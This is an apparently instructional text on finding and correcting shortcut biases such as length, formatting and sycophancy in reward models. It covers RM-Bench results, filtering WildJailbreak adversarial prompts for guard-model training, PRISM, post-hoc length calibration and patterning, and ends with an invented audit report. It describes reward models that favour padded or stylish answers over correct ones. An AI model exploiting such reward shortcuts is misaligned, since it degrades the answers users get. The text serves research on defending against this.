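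Large-scale data selection can work well, as results on RM-Bench show. The benchmark's developers had a language model rewrite responses so that each exists in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. The correct response has the richer style in the easy split, the wrong response has it in the hard split, and the styles match in the normal split. Skywork's developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, and their eight-billion-parameter reward model scored 86.5% on the hard split, compared with 49.3% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models trained on data selected to discourage verbosity can have the opposite bias and prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

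Filtering removes the examples that a baseline classifies easily. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, used it to build a pool of harmful prompts that would be hard to identify from vocabulary alone. They started with 161,430 adversarial prompts labelled harmful in the WildJailbreak dataset. In each round, they trained a TF-IDF logistic regression to separate these from the dataset's adversarial benign prompts, using five-fold cross-validation so that no model scored a prompt it had trained on. They kept the half that the regression separated least well. After drawing three batches this way, they removed near-duplicates, which left 15,000 prompts. Three language models then judged whether each request was feasible, and 13,527 prompts remained.

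A filter like this tends to keep labelling errors, because the regression classifies a harmless prompt as harmless even when it is labelled harmful. Zhang and colleagues took their harmful labels from WildJailbreak, and their judges checked whether prompts were feasible, not whether they were harmful. The filter also removes plainly worded harmful requests, in which alarming words are legitimate evidence. A guard model trained only on the remaining data would be trained on few of the requests that should be easiest to classify. Data filtered against one baseline may also still contain cues that a different baseline would use.

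### Training against a biased model

Product-of-experts training keeps all the data but reduces what the main model can gain from easy examples. Developers first train a partial-input baseline, then combine its predictions with the main model's while the main model trains. For a preference pair, let Δ*r* be the main model's score gap and *b* the baseline's log-odds that the chosen response wins. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each outcome, and rescaling so that they add up to one, gives

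P(*y*⁺ ≻ *y*⁻) = σ( Δ*r* + *b* ).

The main model minimises −log of this probability, so each pair pushes its score gap up with a strength of 1 − σ(Δ*r* + *b*). At the start of training, when Δ*r* is about zero, the strength is 0.1 if the baseline gives the chosen response a 90% chance, 0.5 if it gives a 50% chance, and 0.9 if it gives a 10% chance. After training, developers use the main model without the baseline.

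Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, tested a simpler version on SNLI that only reweights examples. If *c* is the highest probability that a hypothesis-only model gives to any label, the example's weight is

*w* = 1 / ( *c*^λ + ε ),

divided by the average weight. Here λ is 1.5, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With three labels, *c* lies between one third and 1, so an example on which the baseline is completely unsure counts about five times as much as one on which it is certain. Unlike the product, this formula also lowers the weight of examples that the baseline gets confidently wrong, which are the best evidence against the cue.

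The method lowered accuracy only from 89.30% to 89.10% and reduced agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%. But the hypothesis-only model was weak. Mathew gives its accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another, and even fastText reached 67.0% in 2018. So the small loss in accuracy may mean that the training removed only a small part of SNLI's cues. The method also needs testing on preference data, where Mao and colleagues apply a similar idea by training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps.

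### PRISM and several shortcuts at once

A baseline for one cue leaves the others alone. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a method called PRISM (unrelated to the preference dataset of that name) that handles several at once. A program counts each response's characters and computes its type-token ratio, and GPT-4o rates features such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. Writing Φ_j for the value of feature *j*, the training loss is

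−log σ( Δ*r* − λ₁*K* ) + λ₂*R*,

*K* = Σ_j α_j exp( −(Φ_j(*y*⁺) − Φ_j(*y*⁻))² / ω_j² ),

*R* = Σ_j corr(*r*, Φ_j)².

The weights α_j add up to one, and ω_j sets how quickly a difference in feature *j* counts as large. *K* is close to 1 when the two responses have similar features and close to 0 when they differ a lot. Subtracting *K* requires a wider score gap on pairs that the shortcut features cannot separate, so the model learns more from those pairs. Since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, this shifts the gap by at most 0.1 points. *R* penalises any correlation between scores and features within a training batch.

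PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same datasets and 87.0% for the best competing method. On RM-Bench, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, but its accuracy was 90.6% on the easy split and 46.9% on the hard one. Style evidently still had a large effect when the model compared two answers to the same prompt. A correlation across all responses can miss this effect because differences between prompts can hide how scores vary among answers to the same prompt.

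The choice of features also matters. GPT-4o rated helpfulness and creativity too, and many preference labels are supposed to record helpfulness. If *R* includes helpfulness, the training penalises the reward model for capturing a quality it is supposed to reward.

### Correcting a finished model's scores

The simplest score correction subtracts a fixed amount per character. It is hard to set, because reward models use different scales and datasets have different ranges of length. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the correction from the scores themselves. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. For each response, they take the responses closest to it in length and fit a line through their scores, with more weight on the closest ones. They then refit the line several times with less weight on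 outliers. If *r̂*(ℓ) is the fitted score at length ℓ, the corrected gap between two responses is

*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) − ( *r̂*(ℓ₁) − *r̂*(ℓ₂) ).

The correction needs no preference labels or training, and takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on one processor. But it assumes that length is unrelated to true quality on average, so any real advantage of longer answers counts as bias.

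Huang and colleagues applied this length correction to 33 reward models available in August 2024. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by 3.11 points on average when they subtracted a fixed length penalty first, and by slightly less without the penalty. A few models got worse, by about one point at most. Always picking the shorter response gets 60% on RewardBench, so a correction that favours short responses benefits from the benchmark's length cue. The best results came from multiplying the correction by 1.4, which is more than is needed to stop scores depending on length.

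Later tests of the same correction were less encouraging. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that the correction cut the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. But among answers to the same prompt, three of four newer reward models came to prefer shorter answers more strongly than they had previously preferred longer ones.

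Subtracting a fitted length trend from a reward model's scores can introduce a bias toward shorter responses. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has responses of 300 and 400 words that both score 3. Length makes no difference to the score within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.8 per 100 words. After that line is subtracted, the shorter response to each prompt scores 0.8 points higher than the longer one.

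*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* fits the effect of length on reward as a curve, using a small neural network that predicts the reward from length alone. The reward model is trained with the usual loss plus a penalty for correlation with the network's predictions, and training alternates between the two models every eight steps. In the published example, the reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, so a fixed penalty per token would overcorrect long responses.

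| Share of pairs ranked correctly | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After | Gemma2-9B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators chose the longer response | 80.72% | 73.60% | 80.86% | 69.07% |
| Annotators chose the shorter response | 56.88% | 65.70% | 47.63% | 66.38% |
| All pairs | 70.14% | 69.75% | 66.42% | 67.34% |

The drop in accuracy in the first row does not necessarily mean the model got worse, because a model that always picked the longer response would score 100% there. Overall accuracy barely changed, and language models trained with the corrected rewards wrote shorter answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred more often.

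### When a repair removes real signal

Length is sometimes closely correlated with quality. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics, 16,384 sampled answers were scored. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth to 0.13 for answers that reached the length limit. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 0.92 to 0.14. Making the scores independent of length would therefore have removed much of their information about correctness.

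Wang and colleagues tested patterning, a method that doesn't require naming a cue in advance. They estimated how changing each training pair's weight would affect a reward model's loss on RM-Bench's three splits. They then used these estimates to calculate weights that should lower the loss on the hard split and raise it on the easy one, and retrained the model with those weights. For comparison, they also set weights by length alone, giving less weight to pairs in which the chosen response was longer.

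| Training of Gemma 2 9B, one run each | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length-only weights | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only correction gained 30 points on the hard split but lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2, where patterning lost 1.5. It also reversed the bias, so the model did better on the hard split than on the easy one. Over five runs, patterning gained 14.2 points on the hard split and lost 1.4 on RewardBench 2.

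The comparison is not a fair test of length corrections in general. Wang and colleagues scaled the length-only weights to match patterning's and did not tune them. Their formula gives a pair a negative weight once its chosen response's length advantage is about 0.4 standard deviations above average, and they handle negative weights by swapping the chosen and rejected labels. A gentler version might do much better. Patterning also has drawbacks, since its weights took about 2,000 GPU-hours to estimate and came from the same benchmark used to measure the improvement.

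Patterning also removed some real signal. RM-Bench includes harmless prompts that sound alarming, where the correct response is a full answer and the incorrect one is a refusal. Accuracy on the easy version of these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the preferred response was a full answer and the rejected one was a refusal at most half as long. The longer response in these pairs was better because it helped the user, but their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall. Setting those weights back to 1 raised accuracy to 83.0% and preserved the gain on the hard split.

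They could find this loss because they compared examples where style and correctness agree with examples where they conflict, separately for each kind of prompt. Auditors should do the same before and after any repair, and include pairs that match on the cue. A successful repair should bring accuracy on agreeing and conflicting pairs closer together while accuracy on matched pairs holds steady. A fall on matched pairs suggests the model has lost something besides the cue, and higher accuracy on conflicting pairs than on agreeing ones means the repair overcorrected.

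*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tested two score corrections on RewardBench, a length penalty and Huang and colleagues' regression. Both often raised accuracy on pairs where length conflicted with the label while lowering it on pairs where length agreed. Adjusting individual neurons instead raised accuracy on the conflicting pairs without lowering overall accuracy.

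RM-Bench varies style independently of correctness, so it cannot show whether a repair has removed useful information that length carries in ordinary data. Checking for this loss requires a second test on natural responses with new human labels.

### Which repair fits which finding

| Finding | Repair | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The data contain a cue, but the tested models ignore it | Balance the test set, or report conflicting examples separately | Whether new models use the cue |
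| Models use a cue that should not matter | Add missing combinations or balance the training data; if that is impractical, train against the cue; correct the scores if retraining is impossible | Agreeing, matched and conflicting examples |
| Models use a cue that carries real information | Add examples that separate the cue from the information, and correct scores only partly | Whether real improvements that change the cue still raise the score |

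When models ignore a cue, changing their training risks side effects for no benefit. The test set still needs attention, because a future model could use the cue to get a high score.

If nobody can retrain a guard model, developers can switch off the components that respond to refusal phrases instead of correcting its scores. With Huang and colleagues' method, developers can easily apply part of the correction by multiplying it by a number below 1. In one of their experiments, a language model trained on uncorrected rewards wrote answers averaging 2,404 characters. The average was 2,194 with 60% of the correction and 1,867 with all of it. The right strength depends on how much of the length effect is legitimate, which developers can estimate only from human judgements, such as the comparison of padded and denser answers proposed earlier.

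After any repair, auditors should rerun every baseline and reliance test, including those for cues they did not try to fix. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can shift a model towards others.

### A completed report

This one-page report describes an invented dataset of 10,000 preference pairs about cooking, each with a different prompt. Four language models wrote the responses, and annotators followed the rule "choose the answer that would help this user more". The intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

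| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended dependence | Written before the first run: the prompt alone should be useless. Length should help a little, with at most 58% accuracy, because fuller answers are sometimes better. Padding should never help. |
| Slices | Prompt only; length; length and formatting; first 20 words of each response; full responses without the prompt |
| Predictors | "Pick the longer response"; logistic regression on counts and length bands; TF-IDF with logistic regression; a fine-tuned language model |
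| Splits | 8,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing, with similar prompts on the same side. A second test uses 500 pairs involving a writer model that is absent from training. |
| Chance level | 50%, with responses in random order |
| Scores with intervals | Prompt only: 50.4% (48.2 to 52.6). Longer response: 61.0% (58.9 to 63.1). Length and formatting: 62.5% (60.4 to 64.6). First 20 words: 56.0% (53.8 to 58.2). Responses only: 68.0% (66.0 to 70.0), or 63.0% (58.8 to 67.2) with the new writer model. |
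| Full-input comparison | The reward model scores 75.0% (73.1 to 76.9), which is 7.0 points (4.9 to 9.1) above the response-only baseline. |
| Residual accuracy | 54.6% (51.1 to 58.1) on the 780 pairs where annotators chose the shorter response, compared with 88.0% on the other 1,220 |
| Reliance tests | On 400 pairs that the model ranked correctly, padding the rejected response flipped 17% of preferences. A paraphrase of equal length flipped 4%. The difference is 13 points (9 to 17). People checked 100 padded responses and found new information in four. |
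| Slices not tested | Prompt type combined with length; tone; the ends of responses |
| Claim the evidence allows | Length predicts these labels better than the auditors expected. The reward model also favours padding, which is a fault under the labelling rule. Whether the annotators favoured padding too is unknown, and the untested slices may contain other cues. |
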